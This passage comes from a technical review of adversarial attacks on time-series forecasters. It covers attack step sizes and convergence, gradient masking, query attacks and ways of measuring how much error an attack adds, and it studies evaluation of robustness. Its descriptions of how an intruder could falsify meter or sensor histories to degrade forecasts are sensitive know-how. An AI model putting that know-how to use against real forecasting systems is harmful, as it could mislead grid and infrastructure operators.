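The clean squared errors sum to 0.300. If each window could have its own false value, the sum would rise to 0.379. With a single shared value, raising the reading by 0.1 gives 0.351, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.259, which is below the clean error. Two of the three windows have negative gradients, but the three gradients sum to 0.60 − 0.12 − 0.02 = +0.46, so the attack should raise the shared value.

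Su and colleagues turn this into an attack on a whole test period. They define a single perturbation pₜ for each timestamp and each variable, limited to 10% of the reading. In every iteration, the method cuts the perturbed series into overlapping windows, computes the input gradient of each window, and adds up the gradients for each timestamp from all the windows that contain it. It keeps a running sum of these totals across iterations, a technique called momentum, and the sign of that sum determines the step. Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass per window, about as much computation as PGD.

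The version below combines this rule with a mask and computed features. The array b holds the limit for each raw reading, and the code never writes to v.

```
given:  original readings v, mask m, limits b, step size α, steps K

p ← m × random values between −b and +b

repeat K times:
    G ← 0
    for each window start n:
        inputs ← features(v + p), for readings n to n+L−1
        labels ← v, for readings n+L to n+L+H−1
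        G ← G + gradient of loss(f(inputs), labels) with respect to p
    p ← clip(p + α × m × sign(G), −b, +b)
```

The labels come from v alone. It is easy to take them from the altered series by mistake, because the attack now produces one complete series that looks like a natural replacement for the original file.

The researchers tested four models: FreTS, which uses simple fully connected layers; SegRNN, which is recurrent; TimesNet, which is convolutional; and iTransformer. They used ETT and data on electricity consumption and road occupancy, and forecast 96 hours from the previous 96. For comparison, they ran existing attacks on each window separately and kept one randomly chosen value per timestamp. One of these attacks, MI-FGSM, uses momentum as the new method does, so the two differ mainly in that the new method sums gradients across windows. The table gives the rise in MSE, averaged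 over the four models.

| Dataset | Clean MSE | MI-FGSM, random choice of value | Gradients summed over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 0.408 | +6.4% | +10.9% |
| Electricity | 0.204 | +8.4% | +25.7% |
| Traffic | 0.570 | +3.1% | +9.5% |

PGD with the random choice did less damage than MI-FGSM on all three datasets. The summed method was the strongest on every model and dataset, but iTransformer greatly increases its average on electricity. iTransformer's error rose by 55.6% there, and the average rise without it is about 19%. This may be because iTransformer compares the series with one another, which lets changes to many series act together on each forecast, but the experiment doesn't test this.

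Choosing at random is a weak way to make the older attacks consistent. In the three-window example, it picks the harmful value only a third of the time, and the expected total error is 0.289, below the clean 0.300. On the real traffic series, several adapted attacks also reduced SegRNN's error, including PGD, which reduced it by 0.8%. The table therefore shows that summing gradients is better than choosing at random, but not how it compares with a more careful rule, such as averaging the conflicting perturbations.

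Su and colleagues also removed the consistency requirement in one test, on TimesNet with the traffic data. The figures are rises in MSE.

| Method | A separate value in each window | One value per timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | +59.6% | +2.8% |
| FGSM | +85.9% | +3.8% |
| FGSM with a predicted direction | +105.3% | +1.2% |
| Gradients summed over windows | not applicable | +15.5% |

PGD's effect fell by a factor of about 20 once each timestamp had a single value. Part of that fall comes from the random choice, since the summed method still reached 15.5% under the same constraint. The per-window attacks reached 60% to 105%, and the gap between those figures and 15.5% is what they gained from contradictory histories. The gap was measured on one model and one dataset, so it could be smaller or larger in other cases.

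Without the random choice, the method by Jiao and colleagues (third row) beat FGSM, even though FGSM uses the true values. So on this dataset, the method's small effect after the random choice came mostly from making the values consistent, rather than from attackers being unable to predict the direction well, as it had seemed earlier.

In plots of a few samples, Su and colleagues found that summing gradients also makes the perturbation smoother and more regular than window-by-window attacks do. This makes sense because neighbouring readings share 95 of their 96 windows. A smoother perturbation would also be harder to catch with a roughness test.

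Choosing one value for a reading across all the windows that contain it requires future labels, which an intruder would not have. With 96 hours of input and a 96-hour horizon, the last window that contains a reading has labels up to 191 hours after it. The method therefore measures the worst case for a stored record, not what someone could do while the readings arrive.

The attacker's point of access determines whether the per-window or the shared figure applies. Someone who falsifies a meter can set only one value per timestamp, so the shared figure applies. Someone who intercepts each request between the database and the model can send a different history every time, so the per-window figure applies, though an operator might compare two successive requests and notice the difference. The forecasting schedule also matters because it determines how many windows include each reading. A reading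 appears in 96 windows if the system forecasts every hour, four if it forecasts once a day, and one if it forecasts every four days. In the last case the windows don't overlap, so ordinary PGD already assigns each reading a single value.

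## Step size, number of steps, and whether the attack has converged

The step size α and the number of steps K determine how many of the perturbations allowed by the budget and the mask PGD can reach. If α and K are badly chosen, the search ends at a weak perturbation and the forecaster looks more robust than it is. The error under attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and by itself it does not show how large the gap is.

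### How far a perturbation can travel

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each signed step moves a reading by α, so K steps move it by at most Kα. An attack that starts from the unaltered window is ε away from either limit, but a random start can be up to 2ε away from the limit it needs to reach. PGD with a random start therefore needs

Kα ≥ 2ε.

Suppose the gradient favours raising a reading at every step, and the reading's initial perturbation is uniform between −ε and +ε. If Kα = ε, a perturbation that starts above zero reaches +ε and stays there. One that starts below zero ends ε higher, between 0 and ε, and at 0.5ε on average. Half the perturbations start on each side of zero, so the average final perturbation is (ε + 0.5ε)/2 = 0.75ε. For any ratio c = Kα/ε between 0 and 2, the same calculation gives an average of ε(c − c²/4).

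| Total distance Kα | Average final position, start at zero | Average final position, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 0.50ε | 0.44ε |
| ε | 1.00ε | 0.75ε |
| 1.5ε | 1.00ε | 0.94ε |
| 2ε | 1.00ε | 1.00ε |

In a linear forecaster with many inputs, an average position of 0.75ε produces about 75% of the possible shift in the forecast and a slightly smaller share of the possible increase in squared error. With a residual of 0.50 and a possible shift of 0.10, as in the three-reading example, a full attack raises the squared error by 0.110. A shift of 0.075 raises it by 0.081, or 73% as much.

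Choosing Kα = 2ε leaves no slack. If the gradient with respect to one reading changes sign for a single step, that reading loses two steps, one in the wrong direction and one to undo it. A common default is α = 2.5ε/K, which gives α = 0.025 for ten steps and ε = 0.1.

The same rule holds for an ℓ2 budget with normalised steps, since the allowed ball is 2ε across and each step has length α. If the step size shrinks during the attack, the step sizes must sum to at least 2ε. When the step size falls linearly from α₀ to zero, the sum is about Kα₀/2, so α₀ must be at least 4ε/K.

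The rule fails for the raw-gradient steps that Govindarajulu and colleagues use, because the distance each step moves a reading depends on the size of the gradient. With their step size of ε, the reading with the smallest weight in the three-reading example would need nine such steps to reach its limit, but only one signed step of ε.

### A random start with too little distance

Su and colleagues used ten steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1. Those steps can move each input value by at most 0.1 in total, but a random start may need to move it by up to 0.2 to get from one edge of the budget to the other. PGD raised the error less than the basic iterative method on ETT and on their other two datasets. The table gives the rise in MSE, averaged over their four models.

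| Dataset | FGSM | Basic iterative method | PGD | PGD relative to the basic iterative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.1% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 0.73 |
| Electricity | 8.0% | 7.5% | 5.4% | 0.72 |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 0.61 |

In Su and colleagues' results, PGD was weaker than both the basic iterative method and single-step FGSM on all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although they describe it as stronger and more reliable than the basic iterative method. The shortage of distance would give a ratio of about 0.75 when the rises are small, and the first two rows are close to that.

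The traffic average is lower because of SegRNN, whose error fell by 0.8% under PGD and rose by 0.3% under the basic iterative method. The ratios for the other three models on that dataset are 0.75, 0.74 and 0.76. Both attacks raised the error in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and in nine of those the ratio is between 0.71 and 0.76. The other two are TimesNet (0.59) and iTransformer (0.90), both on the electricity data.

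The transfer attacks show nearly the same ratios. When Su and colleagues applied each perturbation to the three models it was not built on, PGD raised the MSE on ETT by 3.1% and the basic iterative method raised it by 4.2%, a ratio of about 0.74. On electricity the increases were 2.7% and 3.7%, a ratio of about 0.73. A smaller perturbation would produce this pattern on any model that responds almost linearly.

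Su and colleagues do not offer this explanation, which is inferred from their published settings. They mention the uniform random start when they define PGD but not when they list their experimental settings. They also altered every older attack to fit their rule of one value per timestamp, which weakened all of them. That change does not easily explain the gap, because it applied equally to the basic iterative method. In the one test without the rule, on TimesNet and the traffic data, PGD raised the error by 59.6% and the basic iterative method by 85.9%, a ratio of 0.69. The squared-error formula predicts a ratio below 0.75 for larger shifts, and for a linear forecaster the ratio can fall to 0.56.

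Running PGD again with α = 0.02 would test whether distance is the cause. If it is, PGD should match or slightly exceed the basic iterative method.

In the same test, FGSM and the basic iterative method both raised the error by 85.88%. The basic iterative method, taking ten steps of ε/10 from zero, ends at the same perturbation as FGSM only if no gradient sign changes between steps, because one reversal leaves a reading at 0.8ε instead of ε. It is surprising that the signs would stay the same in an attack that nearly doubles the error. TimesNet may respond almost linearly over this range, or the code may have reused the gradient from the unaltered window at every step. In either case, the comparison shows little about what iteration can achieve against a forecaster.

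### What a large step does

Large steps cover the distance easily but can jump over the best perturbation. Suppose the forecast error rises as one reading increases, peaks at a perturbation of 0.065 and then falls. The perturbation budget is 0.1, the random start is −0.08, and the attack takes ten steps.

| Step size α | Path of the perturbation | Closest position to the peak | Distance from the peak |
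|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | climbs slowly to −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.095 |
| 0.02 | climbs, then alternates between 0.06 and 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 0.06 | climbs, then alternates between 0.04 and 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | alternates between 0.10 and −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.035 |

Once α is at least 2ε, each step moves every reading with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. This doesn't matter for a linear forecaster with a single output, because its worst perturbation has every reading at a limit. It weakens the attack when the error peaks inside the range, and in targeted attacks, where the best perturbation is usually the one that brings the forecast to the target rather than past it.

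A fixed step size α can be too small for one series and too large for another. Zhang and colleagues used 300 steps of 0.05. If every window is standardised, those steps cover more than seven times the distance that their largest budget requires. If the attack uses the same fixed step on raw values, a nearly flat window with a variance of 0.01 would get a budget between 0.0025 and 0.01 under their variance rule. Each step would then be 5 to 20 times the budget, so PGD could only jump from one end of the allowed range to the other.

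### Restarts, shrinking steps and Auto-PGD

A single run of PGD can settle at a local peak, where any small change reduces the error even though a larger error exists elsewhere within the budget. Repeating the attack from other random starts makes it more likely to find the larger error. In the temperature example, where the forecast climbs steeply above a threshold slightly higher than the current reading, 40% of random starts lead to the larger error. The chance that at least one start finds it is 92% with five starts and 99% with ten.

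Restarts help much less when several readings have to start in the right place at once. If five readings each independently have a 40% chance of doing so, all five will in only about 1% of runs, and the evaluator would need about 290 restarts for a 95% chance of finding the peak. An attack that uses structure in the data, for example by raising a block of neighbouring readings together, may find it sooner.

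The evaluator should keep the worst result for each window across runs. Suppose one run gives errors of 3 and 5 MW on two windows and another gives 4 and 4 MW. Each run averages 4 MW, but the worst results for the two windows average 4.5 MW. When one perturbation covers a whole test period, the evaluator has to keep one complete run instead, because combining windows from different runs would give the same meter reading several values. In both cases, one of the starts should be the unaltered window, which adds little computation and helps if the steps can't carry the attack far enough from a random start.

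Shrinking the step during an attack lets the early steps cover more distance and the later ones search more precisely. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced Auto-PGD, which shrinks the step according to the search's progress instead of a fixed schedule. Govindarajulu and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD to forecasting.

1. It takes an ordinary PGD step, then blends it with the previous movement, a technique called momentum. With a weight of 0.75 on the new step and 0.25 on the previous movement, two steps of 0.04 in the same direction still move a reading by 0.04. A reversal moves it by only 0.02, which damps the back-and-forth jumps.
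2. At chosen checkpoints, it halves the step size if too few of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss. It also halves the step if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since the last checkpoint.
3. After halving, it returns to the best perturbation so far.

For example, if the required share of improving steps is 75% and only seven of the last ten steps improved the loss, the attack halves the step size.

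*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness* compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on image classifiers, using several step sizes and iteration counts. The loss of fixed-step PGD levelled off quickly, while Auto-PGD kept finding larger losses. On MNIST (handwritten digits), PGD without momentum reached a much smaller loss than the other methods. A flat loss curve can therefore mean that the step is too large to make further progress, even though a perturbation within the budget would cause a larger error.

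The gain from taking more steps may be smaller for forecasting models. Govindarajulu and colleagues attacked LSTM models that predict a share price and household power use from windows of five time steps. In their plots for small budgets, the forecasts under FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD overlap when the aim is to push the share price up or down. On the power data, PGD and Auto-PGD overlap and FGSM deviates slightly. With such short windows and a simple directional aim, a single step probably already moves in nearly the best direction. These results give little reason to expect the same from a pretrained model with hundreds of inputs.

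### An attack without gradients that beat PGD

Anand and Pappas report in their abstract that attacks that compute no gradients caused at least 33% more absolute error than PGD with a small step size. They tested Spacetime, a state-space forecaster, on public benchmark series. In the main experiment, Spacetime predicted the next 12 hours of a single client's hourly electricity consumption from the previous 84. Its clean forecasts were off by 6.53% on average.

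Both attacks had to avoid triggering an alarm that compares forecasts with a reference sequence. The PGD loop starts from the unaltered window, and each step moves the whole window along the normalized gradient by an ℓ2 distance of η, the step size. When a step would trigger the alarm, the loop discards that step and ends, whereas projection would let it continue along the limit of the budget. If η is too large, the first step can trigger the alarm, and the attack then returns the window unaltered.

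The gradient-free attack multiplies every reading in the window by the same number. Near a given window, Spacetime behaves almost linearly, so scaling the readings by a factor c scales the forecast by about c. For an accurate forecaster, the error then has a length of about |c − 1| × ‖y‖₂, where y is the true future. The alarm stays silent as long as this is below its threshold T, which gives

c = 1 ± T/‖y‖₂.

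For example, 12 hourly demand readings of 600 kW have an ℓ2 length of about 2,080. With the threshold of 400 that Anand and Pappas set for this kind of alarm, the readings can rise or fall by 19%. Their full formula allows for the imperfect match between forecast and truth, which reduces this to a 13% rise or a 15% fall. The attack needs the alarm threshold and the true future values, but not the model.

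On the electricity data, Anand and Pappas compared the attacks on 50 windows. The errors under gradient-free attack fell between those under PGD with η = 0.00001 and η = 0.01. At the smaller step size, a thousand steps move the whole window a distance of at most 0.01. They give no maximum number of steps, so how far PGD could move a window is unknown.

The results on other datasets suggest that PGD stopped far too early. If the alarm compares the forecast with the true future and does not go off, the Euclidean norm of the forecast error is at most the threshold T, so the mean absolute error over 12 steps is at most T/√12.

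| Dataset | Clean error | Error under PGD | Error under gradient-free attack | Ceiling set by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.261 | 0.289 |
| US births | 379.1 | 379.5 | 922.4 | 1,299 |

On the births data, PGD raised the error by only 0.1%, although the error could have more than tripled without triggering the alarm. The gradient-free attack reached 71% of the ceiling there and 90% on the traffic data. Results on a third dataset, river flow, are hard to interpret because the clean error of 10.62 is already far above the ceiling of 2.89, and PGD lowered it to 8.89.

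PGD did much better in a separate test on the electricity data, against a version of Spacetime trained to withstand attacks. It reached a mean absolute error of 107.9 kW. The threshold of 400 limits any undetected attack to 115.5 kW, so none could have beaten PGD by 33% in this test. The advantage of the gradient-free attack therefore probably reflects PGD's settings more than any weakness of gradients. Anand and Pappas partly acknowledge this by limiting their claim to a small step size and noting that PGD requires careful step-size selection.

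### When the gradients mislead

More steps do not help if the model's gradients are zero or point in a direction that does little damage. This problem is called gradient masking. Gradient attacks then fail, even though the model can still be fragile.

Rounding is the simplest cause of a misleading zero gradient. Suppose a forecaster rounds the latest reading to the nearest 0.5 and repeats it, so a reading of 0.70 gives a forecast of 0.5. The slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so PGD receives a zero gradient and stays where it started. Raising the reading to 0.76, within a budget of 0.1, would change the forecast from 0.5 to 1.0, while a plain persistence forecast would change by only 0.06. The rounded model is much more fragile than persistence at this reading, but PGD started from the unaltered window shows no loss of accuracy.

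An evaluator who has the model's code can work around this by treating the rounding as if it had a slope of 1 when computing gradients, while still rounding in the forecast. PGD then raises the reading to 0.80 and finds the jump. An evaluator can also detect the problem by comparing two slopes. Backpropagation gives a slope of 0, but changing the reading by 0.1 and dividing the change in the forecast by 0.1 gives a slope of 5.

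Chronos and TabPFN-TS, the two pretrained models that Zhang and colleagues left out of their PGD tests, sort values into bins in this way. Their missing PGD scores are not evidence of robustness. Under a query attack, TabPFN-TS was the second most damaged of the six models on all eight datasets.

TimeMoE, another of the six, was tested with PGD and appeared robust. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a gate sends each part of the input to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. The query attack, SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), uses only the model's forecasts. It picks a direction from a fixed set, tries a step forwards, then backwards, and keeps whichever improves the attack's objective. The table gives the rise in error as a multiple of TimeMoE's clean error.

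| Dataset | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle road traffic | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Web and cloud operations | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Electricity | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| ETT1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Hierarchical sales | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Jena weather | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Solar | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| US births | 0.81 | 1.60 |

On TimeMoE, SimBA did about 1.6 to 10 times as much damage as PGD, depending on the dataset, even though only PGD had access to the model's weights. PGD did more damage than SimBA on every dataset for TimesFM and UniTS, and on seven of eight for Moirai. On the weather data, PGD raised TimeMoE's error by 4% and SimBA raised it by 41%, so a reader who saw only the PGD result would underestimate how vulnerable the model is.

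Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gate disrupts the flow of gradients. Suppose the gate uses expert A for readings below 1.0 and expert B above, and B's forecast is 0.4 lower than A's. The reading is 0.98, the attacker can change it by up to 0.1, and the attacker wants a low forecast. Within expert A the forecast rises with the reading at a slope of 0.9, so PGD lowers the reading by 0.1 and the forecast falls by 0.09. SimBA tries raising the reading by 0.05, which switches the gate to expert B, and the forecast falls by about 0.36. PGD misses this larger drop because the gradient is correct for expert A but doesn't reflect the jump to expert B.

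Their paper does not test this explanation, and ordinary search failure could produce the same result. In a targeted attack that aimed to halve the forecast, PGD left TimeMoE's output 13% further from the target than it started, while SimBA closed 60% of the gap. As with the local offset on UniTS, the attack may have returned its last perturbation instead of its best, or its steps may have been too large. An evaluator could separate these causes by repeating PGD with smaller steps and keeping the best result. Fixing the gate's choices during the attack would then show how much of the remaining damage comes from switching experts.

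### Checking that the attack has converged

An attack has converged when more computation no longer finds a larger error. The standard advice, from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), is to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations on at least a few inputs, and to continue until the curve flattens. Doubling the iterations should then not increase the success rate. The guide was written mainly for image classifiers. A forecaster has no label to flip, so the evaluator can plot the forecast error under attack instead.

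An attack with enough steps to cross the whole allowed range may still not have converged. On common image benchmarks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 and a step of 1 level, 16 steps would cross the range. Carlini and colleagues report that attacks generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations, depending on the dataset, and that some cases needed a million. They also argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000, so an evaluator has little reason to stop early. The ten steps that Su and colleagues used are few by this standard, although forecasters that respond almost linearly may need fewer steps than image classifiers.

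The evaluator has to keep the step size α fixed when doubling the number of steps K. If α = ε/K, doubling K halves the step size, so the attack can still move a total distance of at most ε. From a random start, that may be too short to reach the far side of the allowed region, however many steps the attack takes. The curve then flattens and the attack appears to have converged. Su and colleagues varied K from 1 to 15 for SegRNN on ETT and found that their attack was nearly at its peak after one step. This is plausible only if that step was about as large as the whole budget ε, which suggests that they recalculated α for each K.

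A coarse step can also flatten the curve, so the evaluator should repeat the run with several step sizes, such as ε/20, ε/10, ε/4 and ε, each with enough steps to cover 2ε. It also helps to plot individual windows as well as the average, because a flat average can hide a few windows whose error is still rising.

Running PGD with a very large budget is another way to test the attack. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) did this with image classifiers, whose accuracy fell steadily to zero under seven-step PGD as the budget grew. The researchers took this, and a loss that rose linearly with the budget under FGSM, as evidence against gradient masking. A forecaster has no accuracy that can fall to zero, but if the model uses ReVIN, the strongest attack must produce an MAE of at least the budget ε. This is because shifting every reading by +ε or −ε shifts every forecast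 value by the same amount. For a residual r, the absolute errors after the two shifts average to the larger of |r| and ε, so the better of the two shifts gives an MAE of at least ε. If PGD may change every reading by up to 5 standard deviations and reaches an MAE of only 3 in the same units, it has missed an attack that needs no search.

This minimum does not apply to a model whose output has fixed limits. If a wind-power model can only output values between 0 and the farm's capacity of 40 MW, and the true output is 10 MW, no attack can push the error above 30 MW. The error should approach that limit as the budget grows.

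The attacked error should also never fall when the budget increases, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. Zhang and colleagues found that beyond a certain budget, targeted attacks stopped getting closer to their target and sometimes ended further away, which they attribute to oversteering. A larger budget can't make the best perturbation worse, so the search must have failed to find it. Starting each run from the best perturbation at the next smaller budget keeps the attack from weakening as the budget grows.

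A query attack then tests whether the gradients are useful. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* checked that its models were more accurate under black-box attacks than under strong gradient attacks, as they should be when gradients are informative. The opposite result, as with TimeMoE, means that PGD understates the loss of accuracy. PGD can also be weaker than a gradient-free attack on image classifiers. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) attacked ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, with a method that needs no careful choice of step size. The networks' accuracy was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD, so earlier PGD tests had overstated their robustness.

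The query attack must also converge before its failure can count as evidence that PGD succeeded. Zhang and colleagues ran ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which estimates each slope by changing one reading at a time, and found it the weakest method, but they limited it to 500 queries. Their formula takes 129 forecasts to estimate one full gradient for a window of 128 readings, so 500 queries are enough for three. Three steps of 0.05 move a reading by 0.15, less than a third of the budget of 0.5 in their comparison, if the step and the budget are in the same units. Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on images can need more than 100,000 queries.

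Starting SimBA from PGD's best perturbation uses queries more efficiently, because SimBA doesn't have to repeat the search PGD has already done. Any further rise in error is error that PGD missed.

Some researchers report these checks as a list. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) has an appendix that goes through the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues one by one and includes a transfer attack and a gradient-free random search. For one item, it states that the model does not use masked gradients. The random search is better evidence of this than the statement, because readers can compare its results with those of PGD.

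These checks take a modest amount of compute for most forecasting models. Running six starts of 100 steps each on the 8,641 windows in a year of hourly data takes about 5.2 million forward and backward passes, or some 10,000 batches of 512 windows. The evaluator can sweep step size and number of steps on a few hundred windows drawn from different seasons, then use the best settings on the full test set.

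## Measuring the loss of accuracy

An attack leaves the evaluator with two numbers: the clean error E₀ on the unaltered inputs and the attacked error E₁ on the perturbed ones. Papers usually reduce them to a single measure of degradation:

- absolute rise = E₁ − E₀
- percentage rise = 100 × (E₁ − E₀) / E₀
- ratio = E₁ / E₀

If a model's error is 2 MW on clean inputs and 3 MW on attacked inputs, the error has risen by 1 MW, or 50%, and the ratio of attacked to clean error is 1.5. Readers have to check which measure a paper uses, because "the error rose 1.5 times" could mean a ratio of 1.5 or of 2.5.

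### Why accurate forecasters look fragile

In the linear example, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can shift the forecast by at most 0.10. Suppose forecaster A has a clean residual of 0.50, as before, and forecaster B is equally sensitive but has a clean residual of 0.10.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, clean → attacked | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.20 |
| Rise in absolute error | 0.10 (+20%) | 0.10 (+100%) |
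| Squared error, clean → attacked | 0.25 → 0.36 | 0.01 → 0.04 |
| Rise in squared error | 0.11 (+44%) | 0.03 (+300%) |

The attack moves the forecasts of models A and B by the same distance. B is more accurate throughout, since its error under attack is smaller than A's clean error. B still looks far more fragile when the rise in squared error is given as a percentage, while A looks worse when the rise is given in absolute terms. If the attack shifts a forecast by d and the clean residual is r, the percentage rise in squared error is 100 × (2d/|r| + d²/r²). For a fixed d, this grows without limit as the forecaster gets more accurate.

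In real models too, similar increases in error can produce very different ratios. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, fed faulty sensor data to 21 forecasters. The MSE of N-BEATS rose by 21.1 and that of FEDformer by 23.2, but the average ratio was 54.6 for N-BEATS and only 22.6 for FEDformer. N-BEATS had a clean MSE of 0.449, compared with 1.072 for FEDformer. Zhang and colleagues found that PGD usually raised the error of short-range forecasts by a larger proportion than that of long-range ones. They suggest this is because long-range forecasts are less accurate to begin with, so the same increase is a smaller share of the clean error.

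The absolute rise in error avoids the division but depends on the scale of the series. An extra 5 MW of error is negligible for a national grid but large for a village. Dividing the error by the average size of the true values makes series comparable, but when those values are close to zero, as in a solar forecast that covers mostly night hours, even a small error can produce a very large score.

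The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the error measure. The attack on forecaster A raises MAE by 20% and MSE by 44%, because multiplying every residual by 1.2 multiplies its square by 1.44. When Su and colleagues transferred PGD perturbations between models on the ETT data, MSE rose by 3.10% on average and MAE by 2.26%. If every residual had grown in the same proportion, MAE would have risen by only about 1.5%, so the attack probably enlarged small errors proportionally more than large ones.

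Averaging each window's ratio of attacked to clean error can give a different result from dividing the average attacked error by the average clean error. Suppose an attack adds 1 MW to the error on each of two windows, whose clean errors are 0.2 and 10 MW. The ratios are 6 and 1.1, which average 3.55, while the second method gives 1.20. The 3.55 comes mostly from the window with almost no clean error.

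### PGD against pretrained forecasters

The largest published rises in error under PGD come from Zhang and colleagues' study of six pretrained forecasters. They tested the models on eight datasets from GIFT-Eval, a public forecasting benchmark, covering road traffic, cloud computing, electricity, electrical transformers, sales, weather, solar power and births. The models received 128 past readings and, on most datasets, predicted the next 48. The researchers ran PGD for 300 steps on the four models with usable gradients and the SimBA query attack on all six.

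The error measure is normalised MAE (NMAE), the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute true values. The degradation score is the rise in NMAE divided by the clean NMAE, so a score of 1 means the error doubled. Each published score is an average over all sixteen variance-based budgets.

The table gives scores from the May 2025 version of the paper. The attacked NMAE for TimesFM is its clean NMAE × (1 + its PGD score). This is approximate because the published clean errors have only two decimals and the researchers may have averaged ratios rather than errors.

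| Dataset | TimesFM, clean NMAE | TimesFM, PGD score | TimesFM, attacked NMAE | TimesFM, SimBA score | UniTS, PGD score | Moirai, PGD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle road traffic | 0.07 | 27.45 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.61 |
| Web and cloud operations | 0.91 | 14.59 | 14 | 1.47 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Electricity | 0.27 | 27.25 | 7.6 | 1.45 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| ETT1 | 0.23 | 32.45 | 7.7 | 1.66 | 0.58 | 1.63 |
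| Hierarchical sales | 0.80 | 45.28 | 37 | 3.99 | 1.46 | 1.16 |
| Jena weather | 0.05 | 38.32 | 2.0 | 2.19 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Solar | 0.36 | 48.79 | 18 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 1.05 |
| US births | 0.02 | 30.28 | 0.6 | 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.59 |

TimesFM scored between 14.6 and 48.8, while none of the other three models exceeded 1.63. On the solar data, TimesFM's typical error rose from about a third of the average output to about 18 times that average. A low clean error doesn't explain this gap, because the other three models had clean errors of 0.41 or 0.42 on the same data, and their scores imply attacked errors between 0.56 and 0.84.

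The scores are a poor guide to which datasets had the largest errors under attack. TimesFM had its lowest score on the cloud data, but its error under attack there was its third largest, because its clean error was already 0.91.

SimBA also damaged TimesFM more than any other model on every dataset, so TimesFM was the most vulnerable of the six under both attacks. TimesFM's SimBA scores were only 1.1 to 2.8 times those of the next most damaged model. Its PGD scores were 10 to 29 times its SimBA scores, so an attacker without the weights would have done far less damage using SimBA.

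The low PGD scores of the other models are less certain. UniTS uses ReVIN, so raising every reading by one standard deviation raises its whole forecast by the same amount. Its average score of 0.06 on US births would therefore require a standard deviation below roughly 8% of the average number of births. US births drop sharply at weekends, so the standard deviation is very probably larger. Either the budget was smaller than one standard deviation, or PGD failed to find this shift, which any attacker could make without a model.

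### What the score compares

Zhang and colleagues' attack pushes the forecast away from the clean forecast, and their printed algorithm also uses the clean forecast as the reference in the degradation score. If the algorithm were implemented as printed, the clean error in the score would be the distance from the clean forecast to itself, which is zero. The formula adds a small constant to the denominator, so the score would still be defined, but its value would depend mostly on that constant.

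The researchers almost certainly used the clean forecast to build the attack and the true values to score it. If they had scored against the clean forecast, the clean forecast's own error would be zero, so no untargeted score could be negative. But UniTS has a score of −0.01 on US births under SimBA. Scoring against the true values also fits their warning that the score exaggerates damage when the raw error is very low.

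An attack built without the true values can raise the error in some windows and lower it in others, as in the linear example, so the score can be zero even when the forecasts have changed. UniTS's SimBA scores, which range from −0.01 to 0.23, may hide such changes. An evaluator can reveal them by also reporting the average distance between the attacked and clean forecasts.

### Newer models and familiar test data

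The TimesFM scores are for a 200-million-parameter version. In the same study, the 500-million-parameter version was less vulnerable to PGD, which the researchers attributed to its weaker clean forecasts. Google released TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter model, on 31 August 2026, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). There appears to be no published PGD test of TimesFM-3 as of early October 2026, and nobody can infer its score from an earlier model's because the weights differ.

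*Foundation or Formula?* also raises a problem with the clean error. It cites a 2025 study by Meyer and colleagues of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained forecasters. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any of the models' training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could move the percentage error by 8 to 29 points. If a model has already seen the test series, its clean error may be artificially low. Dividing by an artificially low error inflates the degradation score, even if the attacked error is the same as it would be on unfamiliar data.

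### Random noise of the same size

Any change to the inputs can make a forecast worse, so the evaluator needs to know how much of the added error comes from the attack's choice of direction. In the linear example, the weights are (0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and each reading can move up or down by 0.1. The eight combinations of signs shift the forecast by ±0.10, ±0.08, ±0.04 or ±0.02, and half of them reduce the error. The average squared error over all eight is 0.2546, 1.8% above the clean error of 0.25, whereas PGD raises the clean error by 44%.

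With a window of three readings, one random draw in eight matches PGD exactly. In longer windows, random changes mostly cancel out, so the gap in accuracy loss between random noise and the attack usually widens.

*EIDOS* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster of the same name, shows how much harm undirected noise can do. It adds Gaussian noise to the histories in GIFT-Eval and measures the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), an error measure for forecasts given as probability distributions.

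| Noise, in standard deviations of the series | CRPS of EIDOS | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.581 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0.621 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.668 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 32% |

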